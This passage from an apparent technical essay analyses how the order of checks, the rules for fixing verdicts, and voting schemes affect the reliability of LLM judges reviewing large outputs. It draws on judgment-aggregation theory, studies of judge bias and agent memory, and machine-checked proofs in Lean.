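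If the two judgments conflict, the case should go to a supervisor, because asking the later checker to reconsider invites the kind of reversal that Tang and Lin measured. Software should compare the two judgments, since a judge that has seen the earlier verdict may not report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues gave their judges a way to report conflicts between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

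## Choosing the order of the checks

In the hospital plan, the checker has to fail the appendix only because it is checked last. If the appendix is checked first, it passes, and one of the other two parts has to fail instead. An organiser who fixes earlier verdicts and sets the order of the checks therefore also chooses which part will fail if the verdicts conflict.

### List's model of decisions made in sequence

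List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, analysed this problem for anyone who decides connected questions one at a time. The working paper became a journal article in 2004. In the model, an agent, which can be one person or a whole group, takes up a list of claims in a set order. The agent has an initial disposition on each claim, meaning the verdict it would give if it considered that claim alone. It then follows what List calls the *priority-to-the-past* rule:

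- If the claims accepted so far imply the new claim or its negation, the agent accepts whatever they imply, even against its own disposition.
- If they imply neither, the agent follows its disposition.

The agent never adds a claim that contradicts the earlier ones, so the final set is always consistent, though some of its claims may be false. List thinks the rule makes most sense when the order follows the logical priority of the claims, when the law requires respect for precedent, or when reversing a decision would cost too much.

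*Order-dependence* means that the final set of verdicts changes when checkers run the same checks in a different order. List calls this path-dependence and defines two forms. It is *weak* if two orders give different results, and *strong* if one order leads the agent to accept a claim and another leads it to accept its negation.

The hospital plan has the strong form. We can treat the three checkers as one agent whose dispositions are their three verdicts. Any two of the verdicts are consistent with each other, but together they rule out the third.

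| Last check | What the first two verdicts imply | Verdict that loses |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix | No appointment is lost (Q) | "Appointments are lost" |
| Appointments | P is true and Q is false | "If P, then Q" |
| Records | P is false | "Every record is copied before the switch" (P) |

List proves that strong order-dependence occurs if and only if the agent's dispositions cannot all be true. The proof uses the fact that if the dispositions conflict, some of them imply a claim and others imply its negation. The agent then accepts whichever of the two is implied by the group placed first in the order.

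Weak order-dependence can occur even when the dispositions are consistent. Suppose a checker would pass P and "if P, then Q" but has no view on Q. If Q comes up last, the checker must pass it because it follows from the other two. If Q comes up first, the checker leaves it open and never returns to it. List proves that, for consistent dispositions, weak order-dependence occurs if and only if the checker fails to accept something that its other views imply. An organiser can address this by revisiting the open claims at the end.

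### Panels of checkers

A person can avoid strong order-dependence by holding consistent views, but a panel may not be able to, even if each member's views are consistent. In List's example, the three members of a government agree that raising spending on education, health and defence together would require a tax rise.

| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
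| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise, then approves more money for education and health. It must then refuse more money for defence, although two members want it. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three spending increases and must accept a tax rise that every member opposes. Three LLM judges who vote on each part of a large output could end up in the same position.

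Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List considers rules that combine the votes on each claim separately and in the same way. No such rule guarantees that the result won't depend on the order in which the claims are decided if members may hold any consistent set of views, all members count equally, and the group must decide every claim.

Dropping one of these conditions has a drawback. If the group accepts only what every member accepts, it leaves many claims undecided. List shows that for m separate claims, requiring a majority of more than (m − 1)/m prevents strong order-dependence, though the weak form can remain. With 20 claims this means more than 95%, so a panel of up to 20 checkers would have to be unanimous. Letting one checker decide everything also works, but it gives up the benefit of a panel.

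Majority voting gives consistent verdicts under List's condition, which is that the members can be lined up so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every claim, and that member's views are consistent. Checkers who differ only in how strict they are might come close to meeting this condition.

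### Who benefits from the order

When the result depends on the order of the checks, whoever sets the order has power over the result. In List's example, a minister who wants more defence spending should ask for the vote on taxes to come last. A hospital manager who wants the plan approved could likewise have the appendix checked last, without changing anyone's verdict or hiding any evidence.

Publishing a fixed order in advance stops this kind of manipulation, but members can still vote against their own views. Suppose taxes come first and defence last, and member 3 cares most about defence. Member 3 supports more money for health but can vote against it to leave room for the defence increase to pass. Similarly, a checker who expects an early pass to overrule a later warning has a reason to fail the early part dishonestly.

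List proves that if every order gives the same result, no single member can gain by misreporting a view, as long as an extra vote for a claim never counts against it. Testing other orders is therefore useful even when the organiser doesn't plan to use them.

### Counting the errors

When the three hospital verdicts conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose exactly one is.

| Position of the wrong verdict | Chance in a random order | Effect of the rule | Wrong verdicts afterwards |
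|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1/3 | Corrects it | 0 |
| First or second | 2/3 | Keeps it and reverses a right verdict | 2 |

The expected number of wrong verdicts is (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 2), or 4/3. If the three verdicts were left in conflict, only one would be wrong. Fixing verdicts in a random order therefore makes the record consistent but, on average, less accurate.

Now let c be the chance that the organiser places the wrong verdict last. The expected number of errors is

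2 × (1 − c)

This is below 1 only if c is above one half, meaning the last verdict must be more likely to be wrong than the other two combined. It isn't enough for the organiser to do better than chance, which would put c at one third.

This condition is hard to meet when the checkers are similar. If they err independently, and nothing else makes one claim more doubtful than another, the chance that a given verdict is the wrong one is roughly proportional to that checker's rate of false passes. With rates of 2%, 2% and 8%, the third verdict is the wrong one about two-thirds of the time, and placing it last gives 0.67 expected errors. With rates of 2%, 2% and 3%, it is the wrong one only 43% of the time, and placing it last gives 1.14 expected errors. That is worse than leaving the conflict alone, even though the organiser has correctly identified the weakest checker.

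Longer conflicts are even harder. In the ring of ten events described earlier, any nine verdicts settle the tenth. If one claim is false, a random order places it last only one time in ten, and the expected number of errors rises to 1.8. The last checker would need a higher rate of false passes than the other nine combined.

The calculation changes if two verdicts are wrong, as in one row of the hospital table, where P is false and Q is true, so the records verdict and the appendix verdict are both mistaken. A random order then leaves 5/3 errors on average, compared with 2 in the original record. But accurate checkers make two errors much less often than one.

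The count also leaves out that an unresolved conflict stays visible to a supervisor, while a reversal hides it.

### Premises first

The most natural order is to check definitions and assumptions before the conclusions that depend on them. This saves work because each checker can use earlier checkers' verdicts.

Groups can vote in the same way. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes the *premise-based procedure*, in which a group votes by majority on each premise and then deduces the conclusion. The standard example is a court that must find for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge believes there was a contract but no breach. A second believes there was no contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one. The third believes there was both a contract and a breach. A majority accepts each premise,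 so the court finds for the plaintiff, although two of the three judges would find for the defendant.

The procedure affects which errors get through. Suppose three checkers judge two premises, each judgment is independently correct 80% of the time, and the conclusion is sound only if both premises are.

| | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, both premises sound | 20% | 30% |
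| False pass, one premise faulty | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the premises causes fewer false alarms here than voting on the conclusion, but slightly more false passes. An organiser who mainly wants to avoid approving a faulty output may therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion.

Slavkovik points out that the procedure works only when the claims divide into premises and conclusions, and that the premises may not settle every conclusion. When verdicts are fixed, putting premises first can also overrule a direct check of a conclusion, even when that check is better evidence than the premises. It would overrule a test of the finished system that errs 5% of the time in favor of the ten premises in the earlier example, which had an 18% chance of containing an error.

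In the hospital plan, this order puts the appendix last. A warning often comes from a test of how the parts work together, and a checker who follows this order tends to reject such findings.

### Best-supported verdicts first

An alternative is to start with the verdicts that have the most support. The *ranked agenda rule* does this for a group that has already voted on every claim. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, define it as follows:

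1. Rank all possible judgments, both acceptances and rejections, by the number of people who support them.
2. Accept the judgment with the most support.
3. Go down the list, accepting each judgment that is consistent with those already accepted and skipping the rest.

In their worked example, 17 people vote on five claims built from the simple statements p, q, r, s and t.

| Claim | For | Against | Result under the rule |
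|---|---|---|---|
| q | 13 | 4 | Accept |
| p and q | 6 | 11 | Reject |
| p and r | 10 | 7 | Reject |
| p and s | 10 | 7 | Reject |
| t | 10 | 7 | Accept |

The group accepts q first and then rejects "p and q". Together these verdicts mean that p is false, so the group also has to reject "p and r" and "p and s", overruling two majorities to respect one that is slightly larger.

Lang and colleagues compare this with the *median rule*, which picks the consistent set of judgments with the most total votes. Here it accepts all five claims, with 49 supporting votes compared with 48 for the ranked agenda result, and overrules only one majority. A strict ranking can therefore give one well-supported judgment too much weight relative to several others.

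Still, the level of support for each verdict can be a good guide to which one is wrong. Suppose five independent checkers judge each hospital claim, and each is right 80% of the time. The records claim passes 5–0, the appointments claim 4–1 and the appendix claim 3–2. Each vote in the margin divides the odds of a mistake by four, so the odds are 1/1,024, 1/64 and 1/4. If exactly one verdict is wrong, it is the one on the appendix claim about 94% of the time. Rejecting that claim leaves about 0.12 expected errors, compared with one error if all three verdicts stand.

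The estimate depends heavily on the checkers being independent. Five copies of one model may pass every claim 5–0 because they miss the same errors, and the organiser then can't use the ranking to tell which claim to doubt. Checkers who have seen earlier verdicts create the same problem, so the organiser has to collect the votes before fixing any verdict.

When verdicts are tied, the result again depends on the order of the checks. Slavkovik describes a case with 15 voters in which "p", "q" and "not both p and q" each have ten votes. Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not, so the rule can give three different results, depending on which two it accepts first. The hospital plan with one checker per part has the same structure, since every verdict has one vote.

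An organiser who cannot wait for all the votes can use a procedure by Peleg and Zamir, which *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) restates. The group sets the order of the claims in advance, then takes a majority vote on each one unless earlier results already force the answer. This is List's rule applied to a panel, and it depends entirely on choosing a good order at the start.

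### Most relied-on verdicts first

Fixing the most relied-on verdicts first gives later checkers settled results to work from and avoids a late reversal that would force people to redo much of the work.

A small extension of the error count shows when this is sensible. Let D be the number of wrong verdicts that follow from an error in one verdict, counting the verdict itself, and let w be the chance that the verdict is the wrong one in a conflict. Reversing it removes D errors if it was wrong and adds about D if it was right. The expected change is

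D × (1 − 2w)

In the earlier branching example, a foundational verdict had a D of 8.1 when t was 0.5. Suppose such a verdict conflicts with two others that have a D of 1, and all three are equally likely to be wrong. Reversing the foundational verdict adds 2.7 errors on average, while reversing one of the others adds 0.33. If the organiser has to reverse a verdict, it should be one that few others rely on, so the most relied-on verdicts should come first.

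But if the foundational verdict has a 60% chance of being the wrong one, reversing it removes 1.6 errors on average, so protecting it because so much depends on it would be a serious mistake. Having more dependents increases how much is at stake, but whether to reverse a verdict depends on its chance of being wrong. If w is below one half for every verdict in the conflict, any reversal is expected to do harm, and the organiser does better to leave the conflict open and get more evidence.

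### Comparing several random orders

If checkers have recorded their judgments independently, software can apply the priority-to-the-past rule to those judgments in many orders. A verdict that never changes across these orders does not conflict with the others, and any verdict that does change is worth rechecking.

A few random orders are enough to detect a simple conflict. In the hospital plan, the result depends only on which check comes last. Two random orders end with different checks two-thirds of the time, and the chance that five random orders all end with the same check is about 1%. In the ring of ten, that chance is already 1% with three orders.

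Taking a majority vote over the orders does not resolve the conflict. Each of the three hospital verdicts is overturned in one-third of the orders and kept in the rest, so a vote restores all three original verdicts, including the contradiction. Comparing the orders can show that there is a mistake, but someone still has to find it.

### When the order changes the judgments themselves

So far, the order has affected only how the rule combines the judgments. An LLM may also judge the same item differently when other items come before it.

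Xie and Alanwar tested this in October 2026 with three tasks: judging whether social media comments were harmful, grading short student answers, and rating reviews. Each task had 2,000 items, which the judges assessed in batches of 25. The items were independent, so a good judge's verdict on an item should not change with the batch.

For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving the items to new random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions about harm and student answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed 4–8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions in new batches. On the reviews, which were easier to judge, the smaller models changed only 2.9–3.9%.

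In one example, a model marked a correct student answer as correct when it graded the answer alone. When it graded the same answer as part of three different batches, it marked the answer as partly correct in two and correct in the third, with high confidence each time.

Most of the changed decisions came from the order of the other items rather than from which items were in the batch. The judge's own earlier verdicts were part of the cause. Replacing only those verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions about harm and student answers, while replacing only the texts changed 9–26%.

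An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss these changes. The smaller models separated harmful from harmless comments, and right from wrong answers, almost as well when they judged items in batches as when they judged them one at a time, because changes in one direction largely offset changes in the other.

A majority vote over nine orders of each batch still left 52–60% of the differences between batches. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving the judge one ambiguous item per prompt and storing the shared instructions so that the model does not have to reprocess them each time.

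### Acceptance after a rejection

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) studied how one decision affects the next. They gave three LLM judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Each judge accepted or rejected the proposals in each batch in order, making 6,000 decisions in total.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Part of this gap could appear even if the judge had no memory, because accepted proposals are usually strong and the remaining ones are therefore slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this effect can account for at most 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points.

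Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each proposal and the strictness of each batch. For all three judges, accepting one proposal still lowered the chance of accepting the next. Only the previous decision affected Gemini, while each of the last three affected Claude Haiku 4.5.

A balanced set of orders places every item equally often in each position and equally often after every other item. In simulations with six items, balanced orders identified the best item 1 to 3 percentage points more often than random orders when the judge treated the first position differently from the rest. Balancing made no clear difference when the judge treated the first position like the others.

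Averaging over random orders can mislead an organiser who compares two groups of items, such as sections written by two AI systems. Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average quality, one of which varied much more. A standard test on the average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in 18% of cases with 30 batches and 55% with 150. Because acceptance rates do not rise in a straight line with quality, groups of equal average quality can have different average acceptance rates, and more batches made the test more likely to detect that difference. A statistical model of the judge's decisions avoided most of these errors once there were enough batches.

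In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers about other items before each new question. This history shifted the new answers by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items the model was unsure about. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. The direction of the shift is less clear, because Temkit describes a pull towards the earlier answers but reports a negative average score, which the paper defines as a shift away from them.

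### Contrast and fixed verdicts

The pattern in Li and Ding's study is a *contrast effect*, in which passing one item makes the judge stricter on the next. The research proposals were logically unrelated, so accepting one gave the judge no good reason to reject another. A fixed verdict, however, affects only the parts that are logically connected to it, and it forces their verdicts to agree with what it implies. In the hospital plan, the passes on P and "if P, then Q" determine the appendix checker's verdict, whereas the contrast effect in Gemini was at most a few percentage points. Anchoring on a prior score for the same item differs from both, since it pulls a judgment towards the earlier one without any rule that requires it.

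In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the recorded decisions and the facts of past cases had opposing effects within the same prompt. The researchers also had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut cases itself before a borderline one. Its approval rate for the borderline case was 9.4 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials, which fits a contrast effect but could be due to chance.

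The two effects also need different remedies. Judging each part in a fresh prompt removes the influence of unrelated items, but a fixed verdict still influences the later check just as much, because the organiser includes it in the new prompt as a premise. If several parts have to share a prompt, shuffling them at least stops the contrast effect from always falling on the same parts. Shuffling the order in which verdicts are fixed gives the random order of the hospital example, which had 4/3 expected errors.

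## Deciding when a verdict may be fixed

The order of the checks matters only because the organiser fixes verdicts along the way. Before fixing one, the organiser can ask for another check or leave the question open until better evidence arrives. Both take time, and most verdicts in a large output don't need them.

### Weighing another check against its cost

Let q be the chance that a verdict is wrong, and f the chance that a recheck would find the mistake. As before, D is the number of wrong verdicts that would follow from an error, counting the verdict itself. If each wrong verdict costs L hours to put right and a recheck takes C hours, the recheck pays for itself when

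q × f × D × L > C

Suppose q is 2%, f is 80%, L is ten hours and C is one hour. The table shows how many hours the next recheck saves on average, assuming that rechecks are independent and that earlier ones found nothing wrong.

| Verdict | D | No recheck yet | After one recheck | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports 39 others, none of which can recover (t = 1) | 40 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Supports 39 others, and t is 0.5 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
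| Supports nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The top two rows describe the same verdict under different rules. It deserves two rechecks under the rules in the top row and one under those in the middle row. The organiser can fix the verdict in the last row straight away. Fixing a verdict raises t and therefore D, so the organiser should use the value of t that will apply once the verdict is fixed.

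A low result can also mean that the available recheck is useless. If the only spare checker is another copy of the model that gave the verdict, f may be close to zero, and the recheck will then not be worthwhile under the formula, however doubtful the verdict is. The organiser should therefore also set a limit on the expected damage, q × D × L, and leave the verdict open if the damage exceeds that limit.

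### Leaving a verdict pending

A *pending* verdict is one the organiser has recorded but later checks must not rely on. Suppose the records checker in the hospital plan is inclined to pass P ("every record is copied before the switch") but wants to see the nurses' schedule for the last evening. If "pass" and "fail" are the only options, the checker must either pass P without knowing whether it is true or reject a section that may be sound.

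While P is pending, the appointments checker can still judge "if P, then Q" (where Q is "no appointment is lost"), because that conditional doesn't depend on whether P is true. No checker may conclude Q from that verdict alone, so the appendix checker can pass the report of lost appointments. The conflict between Q and the report then counts as evidence about P instead of forcing a false alarm. Sun's "conditionally closed" steps work similarly.

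The AI agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean used a version of this on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, each theorem statement in the project's shared graph was a "card". An agent could prove a card by assuming the cards beneath it, even if some were still unproved, but the final theorem stayed open until everything under it was proved. On the ninth day, all sixteen steps of one branch were in place but still needed one result. On the eleventh day, the agents proved the last open statement, and the rest of the proof followed within seconds.

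Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, added a pending state to the memory of AI assistants. Their system keeps separate lists of accepted facts, pending claims, and old or rejected ones. If someone reports an unconfirmed promotion for a user, Mia, the assistant keeps her current job as the accepted fact and stores the promotion as pending. If the assistant rejected the report instead, her current job would still be the accepted fact, but the promotion would no longer be awaiting confirmation.

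A model that has a pending list may still use it badly. Xiao and colleagues tested six methods with the same small language model, and the best one left all three lists exactly right after 66% of updates. About 25% of the records that method added to the accepted list did not belong there, compared with 28–34% for the others. In runs of 200 updates, each starting from the results of the last, every method became less accurate as the run went on.

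Pending verdicts can also stop the work. If 10% of verdicts are pending and a part relies on five verdicts, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is pending. Each pending verdict therefore needs a note of what evidence would settle it and who will get that evidence, starting with the verdicts that hold up the most work.

### Voting until one answer leads

One way to settle a pending verdict is to collect independent votes until "pass" or "fail" leads by a set number, k. Clear claims need few votes, and disputed ones get more.

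If each vote is right with probability p, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

To see why, take k = 3 and the sequence right, right, wrong, right, right, which ends with the right answer three ahead. Its probability is p⁴ × (1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)⁴ × p. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it equals the overall odds that the right answer wins.

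With p at 0.9, the odds are 9 to the power k:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per claim | Wrong result | At least one wrong result in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | Nearly certain |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% | Nearly certain |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.14% | 75% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.015% | 14% |
| 5 | 6.2 | 0.0017% | 1.7% |

Raising the required lead, k, by one adds about 1.25 votes per claim and divides the error rate by nine. An output with nine times as many claims therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to keep the same overall risk. The organiser can also require a larger lead for verdicts that support many others.

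Voting is much less reliable on hard claims. If p is 0.6, a lead of five still gives the wrong result 12% of the time. If p is 0.4, the wrong answer wins 88% of the time, and requiring a larger lead raises that percentage.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of vote in a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

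MAKER made a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, for every move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next step. No later step could revise it, so the carry-over rate was close to 1, much as it is for a fixed verdict.

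The system completed the puzzle without an error. The model's ordinary answers were wrong about once in 1,000 tries, so without voting the run would have contained about 1,000 mistakes. If the errors were independent, a three-vote lead would cut the chance of any mistake in the whole run to about 0.1%.

The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The number was much higher when the researchers allowed very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and sampled again, which removed some of the shared errors. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

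The puzzle suits voting unusually well, because every step has one exact answer and the prompt supplied a strategy that works. Judging whether a hospital plan overlooks something is less clear-cut. Wrong answers to a puzzle can also differ and so split the vote, but a pass-or-fail question has only one wrong answer, so every wrong vote supports it. Meyerson and colleagues already account for this in their formula by assuming a single wrong alternative.

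### Errors that survive a vote

More votes can't remove an error that every checker makes. Suppose each checker is wrong on 10% of claims, including 1% that all of them get wrong, and their errors on the other 99% are independent. Requiring a five-vote lead before fixing a verdict cuts the error rate on that 99% to 0.001%. But the shared 1% remains, so at least one verdict in 1,000 will almost certainly be wrong. If all the errors were independent, the chance of that would be 1.7%.

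A model is most likely to repeat its typical mistakes. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model computed an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through a chain of 196 dependent operations. For each operation, a separate model gave three answers and the majority won. This suppressed occasional slips, and accuracy on each operation was high. But the model's one characteristic error was to add the numbers correctly and then subtract the wrong multiple of 2³². If two of the three answers contain the same error, the wrong result wins the vote and is used in later operations.

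Repeated review can fail in the same way. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in a number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI systems had missed. Their system found it by searching the proof in parts and judging each suspected error separately. When a lot of other work depends on a verdict, a different kind of check may be more useful than another vote.

### Limiting one kind of error

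The voting formula treats false passes and false alarms alike, but an organiser often cares more about one of them. To avoid discarding rare correct proofs, Nie and colleagues capped the share of valid proofs the system could reject, then tried to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. They call this *one-sided verification*.

The table gives the share of invalid proofs rejected by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with false alarms capped at 5%.

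| Proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | Search for errors, then judge each one |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify, a set of expert-annotated solutions | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% |

Adding votes to the simpler method, up to 64 per proof, soon stopped helping. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't make the model better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Judging a specific suspected error is easier. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they scored, so results on new proofs could be somewhat worse.

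The cap on false alarms makes a rejection much more reliable than a pass. If half of a set of research proofs were valid and the system performed as it did in the bottom row, about 92% of its rejections would be right, but only 69% of its passes. An organiser could consider fixing the rejections but should leave the passes pending. Nie and colleagues likewise send every proof that passes to a human expert.

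An organiser who wants to fix passes needs the opposite arrangement, which caps false passes and rechecks whatever fails. The right cap depends on how many parts are faulty. If 10% of parts are faulty, and the check misses 5% of those and rejects 20% of the sound parts, then about 0.7% of its passes are wrong. If half the parts are faulty, about 5.9% of its passes are wrong.

A sound conclusion can rest on a part that should not have passed. Nie and colleagues ran their system, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found a mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed them all. The main results held after corrections, but a later proof could have relied on one of the faulty steps instead of the main result.

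### What agents admit to memory

AI agents make a similar decision whenever they store something for later use. An agent that works for days cannot keep every conversation in its context, so it writes short memories and uses them as premises in later tasks.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, studied whether such memories follow from the conversations they were drawn from. In one example, a user, Sharon Brown, hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. According to the stored memory, she was actively building the academy with her network's support. Each part resembled something in the conversation, but the conversation did not establish that she was building the academy or that her network was supporting it.

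One remedy is to split a memory into separate conditions and require support for all of them. To test this for drawbacks, Liu and Zhao asked language models to check four more true conditions for well-supported memories, without changing the memories or the evidence.

| Model | Valid memories admitted | With four more true conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.4% | 35.5% |
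| Gemma-4-31B | 93.3% | 2.6% |

Liu and Zhao call this *accumulated verification noise*. Each condition adds a little doubt, and for two of the models the total was enough that they rejected most of the valid memories. Adding requirements for fixing a verdict can therefore do more harm than good, so the organiser should test the list on claims already known to be sound.

The stricter check didn't reliably keep bad memories out either. Of 391 real memories, 78 lacked support in the conversations. The models still admitted 59–89% of those 78 when they checked each condition against a wide selection of earlier messages.

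On later questions that depended on a memory, a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with a correct one, and removing the memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. This is a reason to keep doubtful but useful claims pending instead of discarding them.

### False beliefs in a shared memory

An error can spread further when several agents share one memory. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents read made-up sources over six rounds and proposed claims for a common store. An admission rule determined which claims were added. A separate model then answered a question using only the claims in the store.

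When the store contained one false belief on the subject and no true one, the model repeated the false belief in 97–99% of cases. When the store also contained a true belief, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. Holding a verdict fixed can remove the protection that a true belief provides, because any finding that contradicts the verdict has to be rejected.

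Li and colleagues also tested rules for what to admit. Rules that required two independent sources blocked word-for-word copies of a false claim. But when a copy was reworded, the rules usually counted it as a second source, and the model then repeated the falsehood in 65–72% of cases. A rule that trusted official documents kept false answers to 6–9% overall, but it failed in 70% of cases when a reworded copy carried an official label.

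The researchers even tested a rule given perfect information about which sources had copied from others. It rejected all the copies but accepted false claims 95% of the time when they had independent support, so two independent checkers can still agree on a wrong verdict.

A stored memory resembles a fixed verdict because later work may build on it without returning to the evidence. However, an agent doesn't have to accept a memory. It may fail to retrieve it, notice a conflict or rely on another source. Memories can also change as agents rewrite them. In Liu and Zhao's study, four rounds of rewriting by Gemma raised the share of memories with a shifted time or date from 8% to 70%. The wording of a fixed verdict doesn't change, but any mistakes in it remain unless someone reopens it.

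### When a machine has checked the proof

Lean removes most of the risk in fixing a verdict because it checks every logical step. Later proofs rely only on the statement that an earlier proof establishes. q is close to zero unless the software has a fault or an assumption is false, so even a lemma that supports thousands of others doesn't need its proof checked again.

The assumptions do need checking, because a Lean user can declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, a talk on the classification of finite simple groups, van Doorn (2019) used an axiom that proves any statement. This was reasonable because the aim was to state the theorem without proving it, but such an axiom would make Lean's approval of a finished proof worthless. According to its reference manual, Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so a reviewer can look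 for unexpected ones. The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean also cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Axiom's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). If the translation is wrong, Lean may correctly approve a proof of a different theorem. The organisers of Lean's public leaderboard therefore review new problem statements carefully and let software verify the solutions.

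The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly easy to review: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the Lean version matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

The classification that Axiom describes in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* is harder to review. The theorem lists the finite simple groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups, and its meaning depends on the definition of every item. If one definition were so loose that it covered all finite simple groups, the theorem would be trivial to prove and uninformative. If the definition of "finite simple group" left some out, the theorem could be true but incomplete.

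A contributor to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) expected that defining the sporadic groups would be easy but that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. Such proofs are a useful test of the definitions. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that gives any other number must be wrong.

Intermediate statements need review for a different reason. Lean will never accept a proof of a false lemma, but agents can waste days trying to prove the lemma or building on it as if it were proved. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

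These reviews were ordinary judgments and could be wrong. On the last day, one agent passed a false lemma after arguing that a particular case would work. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof. If the first agent's verdict had been fixed, the second agent would have had to accept the lemma.

The project's proofs also needed to be checked as a whole. During the run, the platform tested each card separately, using placeholders for the proofs of the cards beneath it. When the final theorem was marked "proved", one agent told the team that an independent recheck was still to come. That recheck covered all 29,511 theorems in the final proof, and two separate checking programs confirmed the result.

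## Reopening a fixed verdict

Even a carefully checked verdict can turn out to be wrong after the organiser has fixed it, so the scheme needs a procedure for correcting it. *Reopening* a fixed verdict means judging it again and then re-examining the verdicts that relied on it. There are four steps:

1. **Notice a conflict.** A checker who must accept earlier verdicts may see evidence against them. The checker records the verdict that the rules require and, next to it, the verdict that the evidence alone would support.
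2. **Trace it back.** A supervisor lists the earlier verdicts that forced the result.
3. **Recheck the likeliest culprit.** Someone who has not seen the old verdict judges that part again from the evidence.
4. **Re-examine what relied on it.** If the recheck overturns the verdict, every verdict that needed it becomes pending until a checker has judged it again. All other verdicts stand.

The extra entry in the first step is essential because, without it, the hospital's record contains two passes and a fail that are fully consistent with each other, so nobody has a reason to look further.

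### Reopening the hospital verdicts

Suppose the appendix checker fails the appendix, as the rules require, but notes that the appendix's list of lost appointments looks accurate. The fail followed from two fixed verdicts, the passes on P ("every record is copied before the switch") and on "if P, then Q", where Q is "no appointment is lost". The mistake could be in either of those passes or in the checker's reading of the appendix.

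Suppose exactly one verdict is wrong and rechecking it always reveals the mistake. If some rechecks take longer than others, the verdict most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to recheck first.

| Judgment | Chance that it is the wrong one | Hours to recheck | Chance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 50% | 3 | 17% |
| Appendix | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Appointments | 20% | 1 | 20% |

Finding the mistake takes 3.7 hours on average when the checker starts with the records, and 3.2 hours when the parts are checked in order of the chance of finding it per hour of checking (appendix, appointments, records).

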